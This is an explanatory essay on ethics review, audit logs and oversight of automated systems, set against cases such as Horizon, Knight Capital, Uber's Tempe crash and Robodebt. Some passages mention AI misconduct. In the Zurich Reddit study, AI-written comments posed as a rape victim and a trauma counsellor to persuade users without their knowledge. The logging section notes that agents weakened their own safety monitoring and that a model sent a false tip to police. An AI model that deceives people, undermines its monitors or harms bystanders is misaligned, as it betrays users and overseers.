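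All of this evidence comes from researchers' accounts of themselves, collected by the people who designed the scheme. The evaluation had no comparison group, and a few participants had applied for the grant partly because of the review, so they may have been unusually receptive. Nobody measured whether the changes prevented harm, which would take years and require some idea of what would have happened without them.

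### What is known about effectiveness

Research ethics committees have existed for decades, but when Abbott and Grady reviewed the research on US committees in 2011, they found little about whether the committees protect participants. They found much more about how committees work and how much their decisions vary.

One study of the review process recorded 104 reviews by 20 committees at ten large medical institutions. According to *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science*, the committees asked for changes to the consent form in 88% of reviews, but in half of the reviews they did not compare the study's risks with its benefits. When a study carried more than minimal risk, they did not address ways to reduce it in 21% of reviews. Members may have settled some of these points in writing before they met. Even so, the committees seem to have spent more effort on the consent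 form, which is easy to edit, than on whether the study was worth its risks.

The best recent evidence on ethics review in AI comes from conferences, where reviewers can flag ethical concerns while judging a paper. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied ICLR, a leading AI conference that publishes reviews of both accepted and rejected papers. Of the 2,498 flagged submissions they found, 1,857 were rejected or withdrawn. They traced 446 of these to a later public version and checked by hand whether the authors had dealt with the concern.

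In 217 papers, nothing relevant had changed. Another 153 mainly had new wording, such as an added paragraph on possible harms. Only 76, or 17%, had different methods or procedures, such as a new safety evaluation or tighter access to the data.

Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often made concessions while reviewers could still raise their scores, then left those concessions out of the next version. Usually only one of a paper's three to five reviewers had flagged it, and the next conference's reviewers might never learn of the flag. The authors therefore had a good chance of getting through the next review without changing anything.

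The 17% could overstate or understate what the flags achieved. Some of the 76 teams might have made the same changes anyway. But the study leaves out the 641 flagged papers that were neither rejected nor withdrawn, and some of their authors may have made real changes to get accepted. It also can't count projects that researchers abandoned because of a flag. The study found no later version of 1,411 rejected or withdrawn papers. If flags had ended even one in ten of those projects, the total would be about 141, nearly twice the 76 that changed.

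Stanford's 58% and the 17% from Nishi and colleagues measure different things. Nishi and colleagues looked for changes visible in a paper, so the closest Stanford figure is the four interviewees out of 16, or 25%. With so few interviews, that is not clearly different from 17%.

Stanford's panel has two advantages over conference reviewers. It acts before most of the work begins, and researchers can't take the same grant to another panel that doesn't know about the first panel's concerns. Nishi and colleagues similarly recommend that conferences review ethics early and have authors disclose earlier flags in confidence when they resubmit a paper.

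### Impact assessments

An algorithmic impact assessment is cheaper than a panel of professors because the organisation's own staff fill it in. Since 2023, Canada has required departments to publish the completed assessment and any peer review findings before launch, according to *Law at the Speed of AI*. In principle, a journalist or an affected person can then challenge the answers.

A completed ethics assessment may reveal little about why a tool could cause harm. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) examines a Canadian assessment of a tool that reads and assesses employee reviews. The assessment contains little discussion of why the tool might have undesirable effects. The form begins with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stakes of the decision are very high, and leaves no room to elaborate. For the loan tool, the answer to the question about stakes would be the same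 whether or not the tool used postcodes.

This is one example, and a form with better questions could reveal more. Published studies of whether completed assessments changed a system's design are hard to find. Mitigation points can lower a project's impact level, which gives Canadian departments a reason to improve their projects, but also a reason to answer the questions too favorably. Readers can't tell from the score alone which a department did.

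### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used AI to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where users post an opinion and invite others to persuade them otherwise. They wanted to measure how persuasive language models are. Their accounts did not reveal that AI had written the comments, which numbered 1,783 according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*.

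Some of the accounts claimed to belong to a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, or a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, a second model first guessed the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their old posts, so that the argument could be tailored to them. The instructions to that model falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, as 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reports.

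The faculty's ethics committee had reviewed the project beforehand. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee considered the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules.

Following the last piece of advice would have prevented this experiment, because the forum bans undisclosed AI content and its moderators later said they would have refused permission. So the committee had identified the central problem, but its assessments "are recommendations that are not legally binding", the spokesperson said, and the researchers went ahead.

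The committee also didn't see everything the researchers later did. According to the moderators' announcement, preserved in the AI Incident Database as *META* (2025), the committee had authorised arguments based on values, and the researchers switched to personalised ones during the experiment without consulting it again. The researchers had cited a rule that allows a group application before the details of each study are settled.

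That rule remained in place after the scandal. The University of Zurich's guide for applicants, *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (September 2025), still allows group applications to cover partly unplanned studies for up to four years. If the plan changes, the researchers need to apply again only when an answer on the committee's checklist changes from "no" to "yes", and they decide for themselves whether it has.

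The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it was over. They said they had checked every comment by hand to make sure it was harmless. This human review of every output did not stop the comment from the supposed rape survivor. A person who reads one comment at a time can ask whether it is cruel or dangerous, but deciding whether to deceive these users at all requires looking at the whole project.

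The moderators complained to the university, which gave the lead researcher a formal warning. At first the university defended publication, saying that the project offered important insights and that the risks were minimal, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. After Reddit threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish.

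The committee promised stricter reviews and said it would coordinate with online communities before future experiments. The September 2025 guide does not mention this, although the committee may be doing it anyway. The guide does require researchers who deceive participants to disclose and explain the deception immediately after collecting the data.

A better committee might not have foreseen everything either. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist in Geneva, said she would have asked whether the risk was no greater than in daily life, whether the researchers could learn the same thing another way, whether the knowledge justified going without consent, and whether participants would hear about the study afterwards and be able to withdraw their data. She would also have required the moderators' permission. But she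 admitted that she might not have predicted that the AI would pose as a trauma therapist, which in her view probably meant the study was no longer low-risk.

### What reviewers cannot see

Hurst's difficulty applies to ethics review generally, because reviewers judge a plan rather than the running system. The loan tool's documents probably list "monthly income" as an input, which wouldn't alert an ethics committee to the weekly-pay error. The committee would also have no error rates unless someone had already tested the tool and shared the results.

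Reviewers also depend on what applicants disclose, and applicants who want money or permission have little reason to volunteer bad news. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) makes this point about research funders, whose forms tend to ask about benefits to the public. At the University of Zurich, the person responsible for a study even decides whether to apply to the committee at all, after filling in the *Checkliste für die Selbstbeurteilung von Studien auf ethische Unbedenklichkeit* (2026).

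Independent reviewers can make up for some of this. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes how applicants to the European Union's research programme listed their own ethical issues, while independent experts also screened many of the proposals. Stanford's panel found unmentioned risks in most of the proposals it read. The proposals described the projects honestly, so experienced readers could work out what might go wrong. If the bank's description leaves out the postcode, the committee has no information from which to identify the risk of using it.

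A second review after the work has begun would help committees catch changes of plan. Dawson, Lignou and colleagues (2019), in *Why research ethics should add retrospective review*, argue that approval in advance has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers and that committees should also look back at what happened. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* proposes three stages of review that match oversight to a project's maturity and risk. Under either scheme, the Zurich committee might have learned about the personalised arguments, but only a review during the experiment could have spared later participants from them.

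### Is it for show?

Critics say that ethics review gives organisations a good reputation without changing what they do. The Zurich committee's advice changed very little, and 83% of the resubmitted conference papers had the same methods and procedures as before. Stanford's panel supported every proposal in the end, including the one on stress at work.

A lack of refusals is weak evidence for the charge, though, because a good review should lead people to fix a project before anyone has to refuse it. One Stanford engineer said that the team spent two hours thinking of bad ways to use its own technology because it didn't want to be embarrassed in front of the panel. Some people may also drop a project that they expect a committee to reject, and a study of submitted proposals would miss those projects.

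There is also direct evidence that ethics review leads to changes. Nishi and colleagues note that NeurIPS, another large AI conference, rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 and accepted several others only on conditions. In their sample, some authors removed information that identified people, and others introduced consent procedures. The Stanford team committed to designing its tutors around a teacher in the room, which it would not have needed to do to pass an accuracy test.

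The charge is therefore too broad, but it fits reviews that come late or that applicants can ignore. The Zurich committee gave good advice but could not enforce it. A binding refusal would have protected the forum's users, even though the committee knew nothing about the fake trauma counsellor.

The bank should therefore make the committee's approval a condition of release, and the committee should meet while the developers can still change the list of variables. If it tells them to remove the postcode, it should also ask for proof. Developers could delete the postcode but keep the applicant's nearest branch, which would give the tool much the same information. The committee would learn of this only if someone compared the tool the bank is running with the one the committee approved.

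## Audit logs and the audits that read them

An auditor could check the bank's log to see whether the developers really removed the postcode. If the tool still used the applicant's nearest branch, the recorded inputs would include it.

Logging, monitoring and auditing are easy to confuse because all three involve the same records. A log is only the record. In monitoring, a person or program reads the record as events happen and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. An audit is a later examination by someone who did not build the system.

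Monitoring and audits catch different faults. The bank's monitoring software might compare today's refusal rate with last month's and alert a manager if it has doubled. It would catch a sudden breakdown within a day, but it would miss the weekly-pay error, which has been there since release and so doesn't change the rate. An auditor who recalculates incomes from the payslips would find that error, perhaps a year late. If the bank has a log but no monitoring or audits, the software will record each refusal of a weekly-paid applicant, but the refusals will continue.

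### What a log needs before it protects anyone

A log protects applicants only if the software records the right events, nobody can alter the record, and someone with the power to act reads it in time.

If the log holds only scores and decisions, an auditor can't find the weekly-pay error. She needs the pay on the payslip, the pay period and the monthly figure the tool calculated. To find the drift, she also needs to know which borrowers later missed payments. That information is in the bank's repayment records, so somebody has to link those records to the log.

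People who do wrong have a motive to alter the record. Verizon, an American telecommunications company, also investigates break-ins to computer networks. Its *Data Breach Investigations Report* (2012) describes attempts to erase, hide or corrupt evidence, including tampering with logs, in about a third of cases. The investigators consider this a low estimate because successful concealment leaves nothing to find. AI systems can interfere with oversight too. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that some of its agents had weakened their own safety monitoring. A bank can reduce this risk by sending each entry to storage that neither the tool nor its operators can change. Someone might still switch the recording off, but the gap would be a clue. In one Verizon case, a gap in the remote login records helped investigators work out when the break-in had happened.

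The power of the person reading the logs to act on them depends partly on whom that person reports to. If the bank's auditor sends her findings only to the manager who bought the tool, he can ignore them. She needs to be able to have the tool switched off, or to reach someone who can.

### How many people a delay affects

Suppose a fault makes the loan tool wrongly refuse 50 people a day. If the bank reads its log every 90 days and the fault begins just after a reading, the tool will wrongly refuse 4,500 people before anyone notices. With weekly readings, it will wrongly refuse 350. If the fault is equally likely to begin on any day, the averages are half as large, 2,250 and 175. Anthropic took two months to detect and report a false tip that one of its models had sent to the police. In that time, the loan tool would wrongly refuse about 3,000 people.

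These figures assume that the bank stops using the tool as soon as it detects the fault. If it keeps using the tool for the three weeks the vendor takes to correct the software, the tool wrongly refuses another 1,050 people, three times as many as it refuses in the worst case before a weekly reader detects the fault. A bank that already reads its log every week may therefore gain more from a quick way to switch the tool off than from reading the log daily.

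The figures also assume that the reader notices the fault the first time. If each reading has a chance q of revealing it, the average number of readings needed is 1/q. For a fault that begins just after a reading:

average detection delay = days between readings ÷ q

A thorough quarterly audit with a 90% chance of finding the fault takes 100 days on average to find it, with 5,000 wrong refusals in that time. A quick weekly check with a 25% chance takes 28 days on average, with 1,400 wrong refusals. The weekly check would be as slow as the audit if its chance of finding the fault fell to 7%.

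However, the formula assumes that each reading is an independent chance to find an error. A clerk who glances at the refusal rate every Monday will miss the weekly-pay error every time, because it doesn't show up in that rate. The bank still needs an occasional thorough audit to find faults of that kind.

Reading the logs often also doesn't help much with slow changes unless the reader combines several weeks of data. Suppose the bank follows a different group of 500 borrowers each week, and the share who miss a payment rises from the normal 2% to 3%. The expected number of missed payments then rises from 10 to 15 a week. Chance alone produces 15 or more in about one week out of 12, so a sensible reader would ignore it. Over 13 weeks, the expected total rises from 130 to 195, and chance would almost never produce a rise that large.

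### Records that nobody reads

In 84% of the 2011 break-ins that Verizon investigated itself, logs with evidence of the break-in were available. Yet across the wider set of breaches in its report, which also drew on police cases, log review uncovered only 1%. Outsiders such as the police or a bank's fraud department discovered 92%. More than half of the victims took months or years to learn what had happened.

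Many of the victims were small businesses with nobody to read a log. Larger organisations did better, but log review still accounted for only 8% of their discoveries, while employees who happened to notice something odd accounted for twice as many. Verizon's investigators considered log review one of the best methods because they found the evidence that way themselves once called in.

Verizon's figures include only confirmed breaches, so a company that spotted an intruder in its logs and shut him out before he took anything would be missing from them. The figures also don't show how many of the victims had tried to read their logs. For both reasons, the 1% doesn't measure how likely a careful log reader is to find an intruder.

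Companies now detect intruders much sooner. Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, investigates break-ins around the world. In its 2025 cases, intruders went undetected for a median of 14 days, up from 11 the year before, and victims found the first evidence themselves 52% of the time, up from 43% (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). Mandiant's clients differ from Verizon's, so the two sets of figures don't measure the size of the improvement, but a median of two weeks is much shorter than months.

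Some intrusions took much longer to discover than the overall median. The median was 122 days for espionage and for North Koreans who got remote IT jobs under false pretences. Some intruders who hid in network equipment stayed for nearly 400 days. Many companies delete their logs after 90 days, so by the time they discovered such an intruder, they had already deleted the record of how he got in.

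Some attacks now move too fast for a person reading the logs to stop them. Criminals who break into a network often pass their access to a second group, which may then lock the victim's files for ransom. Kutscher reports that the median time between the break-in and this handover fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. Someone who read the log every morning could have interrupted some of the attacks in 2022, but at the 2025 median only software could react before the handover.

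Outsiders are less likely to alert a bank to a faulty loan tool than to alert the victims of these break-ins. Card companies can trace a theft by noticing that many defrauded customers shopped at the same place. Verizon pointed out that no such mechanism exists for stolen trade secrets, and none exists for wrong refusals either. A weekly-paid applicant knows only that the bank said no, and can't compare her case with hundreds of others.

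### Horizon and the British Post Office

A record can do harm if an organisation treats it as proof without checking it. Fujitsu supplied the Post Office with Horizon, an ordinary accounting system, not AI, and branches began using it in 2000. It recorded each branch's transactions and calculated how much cash the branch should have. If there was less, the sub-postmaster who ran the branch had to make up the difference and could not dispute the figure within the system.

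The Post Office prosecuted many sub-postmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. Around 1,000 were wrongly prosecuted and convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*. The chairman of the public inquiry found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of what they went through.

In *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), the Court of Appeal considered the cases of 42 of the people convicted. The judges accepted Mr Justice Fraser's findings from an earlier civil case. He had found 25 bugs that could affect branch accounts, and evidence that 22 of them had done so with lasting effect. Fujitsu's staff could also insert or delete transactions in a branch's accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, and an inserted transaction would look as if the sub-postmaster had made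 it. In the cases that depended on Horizon, the prosecution had no other evidence that any money was missing.

Fujitsu held much better evidence, a complete and accurate record of every key that people pressed when they used Horizon in a branch. The Post Office relied on summary reports instead, because getting the full record would have taken time and money. Fraser called these summaries confusing and contradictory, and could think of no sensible reason not to consult the full record when a sub-postmaster disputed a shortfall. Under the procedure in Fujitsu's *Management of the prosecution support services for audit record queries* (2007), Fujitsu also handled only a limited number of the Post Office's requests for this record each year and left the rest until the following year.

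Josephine Hamilton called the Horizon helpdesk 26 times in less than three years about problems in her branch. When the Post Office prosecuted her over a shortfall of £36,644.89, it had the full record of her keystrokes on a disc, but nobody examined the record for bugs or signs of theft. The Post Office's own investigator had reported no evidence of theft. She pleaded guilty to false accounting in 2007, after the Post Office agreed not to pursue a theft charge if she repaid the money and didn't blame the computer. The Court of Appeal quashed her convictions more than 13 years later.

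The risk to its prosecutions, as well as the cost, deterred the Post Office from investigating Horizon. In 2010, a senior manager warned in an internal report on a possible independent review that the Post Office would have to disclose any such investigation in court, and that if it appeared to doubt its own system, all its prosecutions would have to stop. The Post Office didn't commission a review until 2012. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry, was satisfied that a number of employees at both organisations knew that bugs in the later version of Horizon produced illusory gains and losses. Payne (2025) quotes his report as saying that the Post Office nevertheless "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

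Each conviction then made the next one easier to obtain. Earlier challenges to Horizon had all failed because the Post Office withheld evidence that defendants needed, yet the Post Office argued that these failures showed Horizon must be reliable.

The bank could make a similar mistake on a smaller scale. If a weekly-paid applicant complains, a clerk may look in the log, see a monthly income of £2,400 and tell the applicant that she earns too little. The log accurately records the figure the tool used. To find out whether that figure is true, the clerk has to compare it with something the tool didn't produce, in this case the applicant's payslips.

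### The Gujarat experiment

An audit is supposed to provide that outside check, but the auditor may have her own incentives not to find problems. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tests what happens when a regulator changes those incentives.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories that could cause heavy pollution had to submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure its air and water pollution, and send the results to the factory and the state's pollution regulator. The rules looked strict. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years, no audit firm could work for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to work.

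The low prices suggested that many auditors weren't taking the measurements. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost roughly 40,000.

The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half under the usual system and, from 2009, changed the rules for the rest in four ways:

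- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The auditors knew about these checks, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

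Towards the end of the second year, the engineers also visited some factories under the usual system, so the researchers could compare auditors' reports with independent readings in both groups.

Under the usual system, auditors often reported false readings. For dust and soot from boiler chimneys, they reported 7% of factories above the legal limit, while the engineers found 59% above it. Auditors put 73% of their readings just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, while the engineers found only 19% in that range. Auditors also invented such readings for some of the cleanest factories, probably because writing down a plausible number was cheaper than taking a real measurement. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits.

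The new rules reduced these false reports by about 80%, from 29% of readings to roughly 5%. Several audit firms worked under the old and new rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, so greater skill alone doesn't explain the drop.

Six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new rules, where a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary between factories. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The overall estimate depends partly on a few very dirty factories under the usual system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimate fell to 0.11, though they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were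 genuine.

The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, which could be chance. The dirtiest factories made most of the cuts, and many were so far above the limit that they could improve a great deal and still break the law. At factories that released waste water without further treatment, one measure of organic waste averaged 191 milligrams per litre, against a limit of 30. A cut of 0.30 standard deviations would bring that down to about 130. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme readings, so factories with moderate violations had less reason to spend money on cleaning up.

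The experiment can't separate the effects of the four changes, because the treated factories got all of them together. There is some evidence that pay mattered, since the pollution that auditors reported in the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, but the researchers didn't randomise its timing. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depend on each other. For example, if factories can still choose their auditors, an auditor can benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone checks a fifth of the readings.

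Many companies that use AI also choose and pay their own auditors, as employers do under New York City's law on automated hiring tools. The incentive to please the client is the same as in Gujarat, but nobody has shown that it distorts AI audits as badly. Checking an AI auditor may be harder because honest auditors who define fairness differently can disagree about whether a loan tool is fair, whereas two engineers who measure the same chimney should get similar numbers. A regulator could still recheck the factual parts, such as whether the auditor really recalculated the incomes she listed.

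### Audit and feedback in medicine

Audits can also change behaviour without penalties, though usually not by much. In many hospitals, someone measures how often doctors follow a recommended practice, compares the result with a standard and reports back to them. *Audit and feedback*, a review updated in 2026 by the medical evidence network Cochrane, covers 292 randomised studies of this method. Across 177 studies that compared it with no audit and feedback, the share of cases in which staff followed the recommended practice rose by an average of 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2).

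The average gives more weight to larger studies. The median improvement was 2.7 points, and a quarter of the outcomes stayed the same or got worse. Many of the studies combined feedback with training or reminders, which contributed to some of the gains. The evidence covers studies up to June 2020, and the reviewers rate their confidence in it as moderate.

If the bank's officers read the scanned letter in 60% of the files that contain one, and feedback helped them as much as it helps doctors on average, they would read it in about 66%. That improvement is worth having if feedback costs the bank little, but the officers would still leave about a third of the letters unread.

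According to the review, feedback seems to work best when it covers one person's work instead of a team's, compares that person with the best performers, and comes with a specific plan from a respected colleague. It also helps more when people have a lot of room to improve. Surprisingly, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects than a single round. Most of these conclusions come from comparing different studies, so other differences between the studies may explain them.

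### Reconstruction, redress and drift

Suppose the bank refused a woman in March, and in November she asks why. The vendor has updated the tool four times since March. Testers can tell her how the current version would treat her, and the officer may remember nothing about her file. An auditor can use the log to identify the version and inputs the bank used in March and reconstruct the decision.

Once the auditor discovers the weekly-pay error, the bank's staff can also search the log for everyone it affected, including people who never complained. Without a log, only people who suspected a mistake and persisted in pursuing it would get a remedy.

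Records did eventually help the sub-postmasters. Fujitsu's staff had written reports on faults and kept a separate log of known errors. The Post Office doesn't appear to have disclosed any of these documents in the original prosecutions, but Fraser used them to trace the bugs. But the raw data of Hamilton's keystrokes no longer existed by the time of her appeal.

Neither the testers nor the loan officer can catch the tool's drift. The bank can detect it by comparing scores with repayments over many months, but only if it still has the scores. The European Union's AI Act sets a six-month minimum for keeping logs, which is too short for this comparison. If a borrower stops paying 14 months after getting a loan, a bank that keeps logs only for the minimum period will already have deleted the borrower's score.

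### Logs as a deterrent

The benefits of logs described so far all come after somebody has been harmed, but supporters of logging can argue that it also prevents harm, because people behave better when they expect someone to check. The Gujarat experiment supports this argument. Audits don't reduce pollution themselves, so the factories under the new rules must have cut their pollution because they expected the regulator to receive honest reports. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the usual system reported more accurately after the engineers had visited one of their clients.

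Deterrence worked there because the regulator could impose serious penalties on the factories. In the year before the study, it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them. Duflo and colleagues expected factories to reduce pollution only if honest reports would lead to penalties that cost more than cleaning up. The same applies to a vendor who could save £10,000 by skipping some tests. If an audit has a 20% chance of exposing the omission, the penalty has to exceed £50,000 before skipping the tests would lose the vendor money on average. If nobody reads the logs, the chance is zero, so no penalty would be large enough to deter the vendor.

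Deterrence also works only on faults that someone could have chosen to avoid. The developer who multiplied weekly pay by 4 didn't know it was a mistake, so the prospect of an audit wouldn't have changed that line of code. It might have made him test the tool more carefully, and the log would then have prevented the error through better testing. The prospect of an audit couldn't have prevented the drift, because the bank doesn't control when interest rates rise.

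The threat of punishment can also fall on the wrong people. Sub-postmasters knew that the Post Office would hold them responsible for any shortfall. Some borrowed money to cover losses that may have been Horizon errors, and others falsified their accounts because they couldn't pay. Both made the figures balance without fixing the bugs.

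## Which safeguards were in place when systems failed

The Post Office had a record that could have exposed Horizon's bugs, but it prosecuted people without consulting it. "The log failed" would be a poor description of that, because an organisation with no log and an organisation with an unread log need different remedies. It's more useful to ask three questions about each safeguard:

- Was it in place for the part of the system that failed?
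- Could it have revealed the fault, if competent people had carried it out in the ordinary way?
- Did anyone act on it in time to prevent most of the harm?

If a safeguard was missing, the organisation may need to add it. If it was in place but couldn't detect that kind of failure, using it more won't help. If it detected the failure but nobody acted, the organisation needs someone with the time and authority to respond.

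### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was an American stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its order router, which was ordinary software and not AI, sent millions of unwanted orders in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) traced the fault back nine years (*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC*, 2013). It found that the router split each customer's order into smaller ones and stopped when it had traded enough shares. Knight stopped using the router's Power Peg function in 2003 but left it on the servers. In 2005, engineers moved the counter that determined when Power Peg stopped, and they didn't retest the function.

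In July 2012, Knight wrote new code for the router and reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers when copying the new code. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

When the market opened on 1 August, seven servers worked correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept trading after it had filled each order. It made more than 4 million trades from 212 customer orders, at about 1,500 trades a second.

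Knight had a warning before the market opened at 9:30. From 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 e-mails about an error described as "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

After the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in an account with a $2 million limit, but no software enforced the limit. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. Technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading, costing Knight an average of over $10 million a minute. While trying to fix the problem, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, and those servers then began running Power Peg too.

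The SEC concluded that a retest in 2005 could have exposed the missing counter, and that a second check of the installation or attention to the e-mails could have prevented the losses. Any one of these safeguards might have been enough. Nobody could have reviewed individual trades at 1,500 a second, and an ethics committee would have had no reason to object to the router's purpose.

Knight's compliance staff had examined its controls the year before. They listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, but didn't consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011, one of Knight's trading desks had mistakenly used leftover test data in live trading and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight corrected that system without asking whether other systems could also send erroneous orders.

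Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying most of the findings (SEC, 2013). The account is therefore the regulator's, and no court tested it.

### Uber's fatal crash in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road, away from any crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's records.

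The software detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as one, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", each time discarding her earlier positions, so it couldn't determine that she was crossing. It also wasn't designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

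The software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking hard, so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software would only slow the car gradually. The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

Uber relied on the operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. She was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The investigators described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, which is closely related to automation bias.

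Each car had carried two people until autumn 2017. Uber then introduced a tablet that made it easier to record unusual events, and cut the crew to one so it could run more cars. It had also disabled Volvo's own emergency braking while its software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies. In Volvo's later simulations of the crash, which assumed ideal sensors, the standard braking system avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car below 10 mph in the other three.

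A camera inside the car filmed the operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber caught 18 operators breaking its phone rule, usually after someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's recordings before the crash. Checking them would have caught her only if she had used her phone on an earlier shift, although regular checks might also have deterred her. After the crash, Uber installed a camera system that sounds a chime and sends a report to a supervisor when the operator looks away for several seconds.

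Testing is harder to code in this case because the crash happened during a test. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and its operators had encountered jaywalkers. Uber had trained them for this situation with motorised dummies that crossed the road, but its software couldn't handle it. When Uber later simulated the crash with newer software, the car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Simulating the same situation before the crash could have revealed the fault without endangering anyone.

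No independent reviewer had asked whether Uber's self-driving cars were ready for public roads. The company's self-driving unit had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager dedicated to assessing safety risks. Arizona's committee to oversee self-driving vehicles met only twice, and the state collected no safety information from the companies, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. A reviewer with the design documents could have asked what would stop the car if the operator didn't brake.

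The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors. Someone who read only the probable cause might conclude that Uber needed a more attentive operator and overlook the company's own failures.

### Robodebt

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It relied heavily on income averaging, a simple calculation that spread a person's annual income evenly over the year.

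Suppose a woman has no work from July to December and claims benefits. She then earns A$2,000 a fortnight from January to June, or A$26,000 over 13 fortnights. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight. The software therefore counts A$1,000 a fortnight as undeclared income while she was on benefits, and the government may demand money that she doesn't owe.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, found that averaging income was inaccurate as well as unlawful. If testers checked only that the software divided annual income by 26, it would have passed, but comparing its results with real payslips would have exposed the error. The government could have made that comparison during the 2015 pilot, before it expanded the scheme.

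Human review was missing from one phase of robodebt where people needed it. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding of "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts". IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* reports that the commission called the removal of the human element a "key factor" in the harm. An official who asked the woman for her payslips could have seen that she had no income from July to December.

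The government had also received correct legal advice before the scheme started. In November 2014, lawyers told the Department of Social Services that averaging "did not accord with legislation", according to LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*. The commission found no evidence that this advice reached the Department of Human Services, which was developing the scheme. In giving legal advice, the lawyers did part of what an ethics review would, because they assessed whether the government should use the method at all.

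Later checks didn't stop the scheme either. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes numerous tribunal decisions against averaging and several inquiries by oversight bodies while the scheme was running. The scheme faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts based solely on averaging until November 2019, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, APRA. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in late 2019.

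The Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, issued under the succeeding government, puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. That government was criticising its political opponents, but the commission's findings support the charge that officials had ample warning. The unheeded legal advice was already five years old by November 2019.

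### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud. It often demanded the full benefit back over small mistakes, which left some families owing tens of thousands of euros. A parliamentary inquiry called their treatment an unprecedented injustice, and the government resigned in January 2021.

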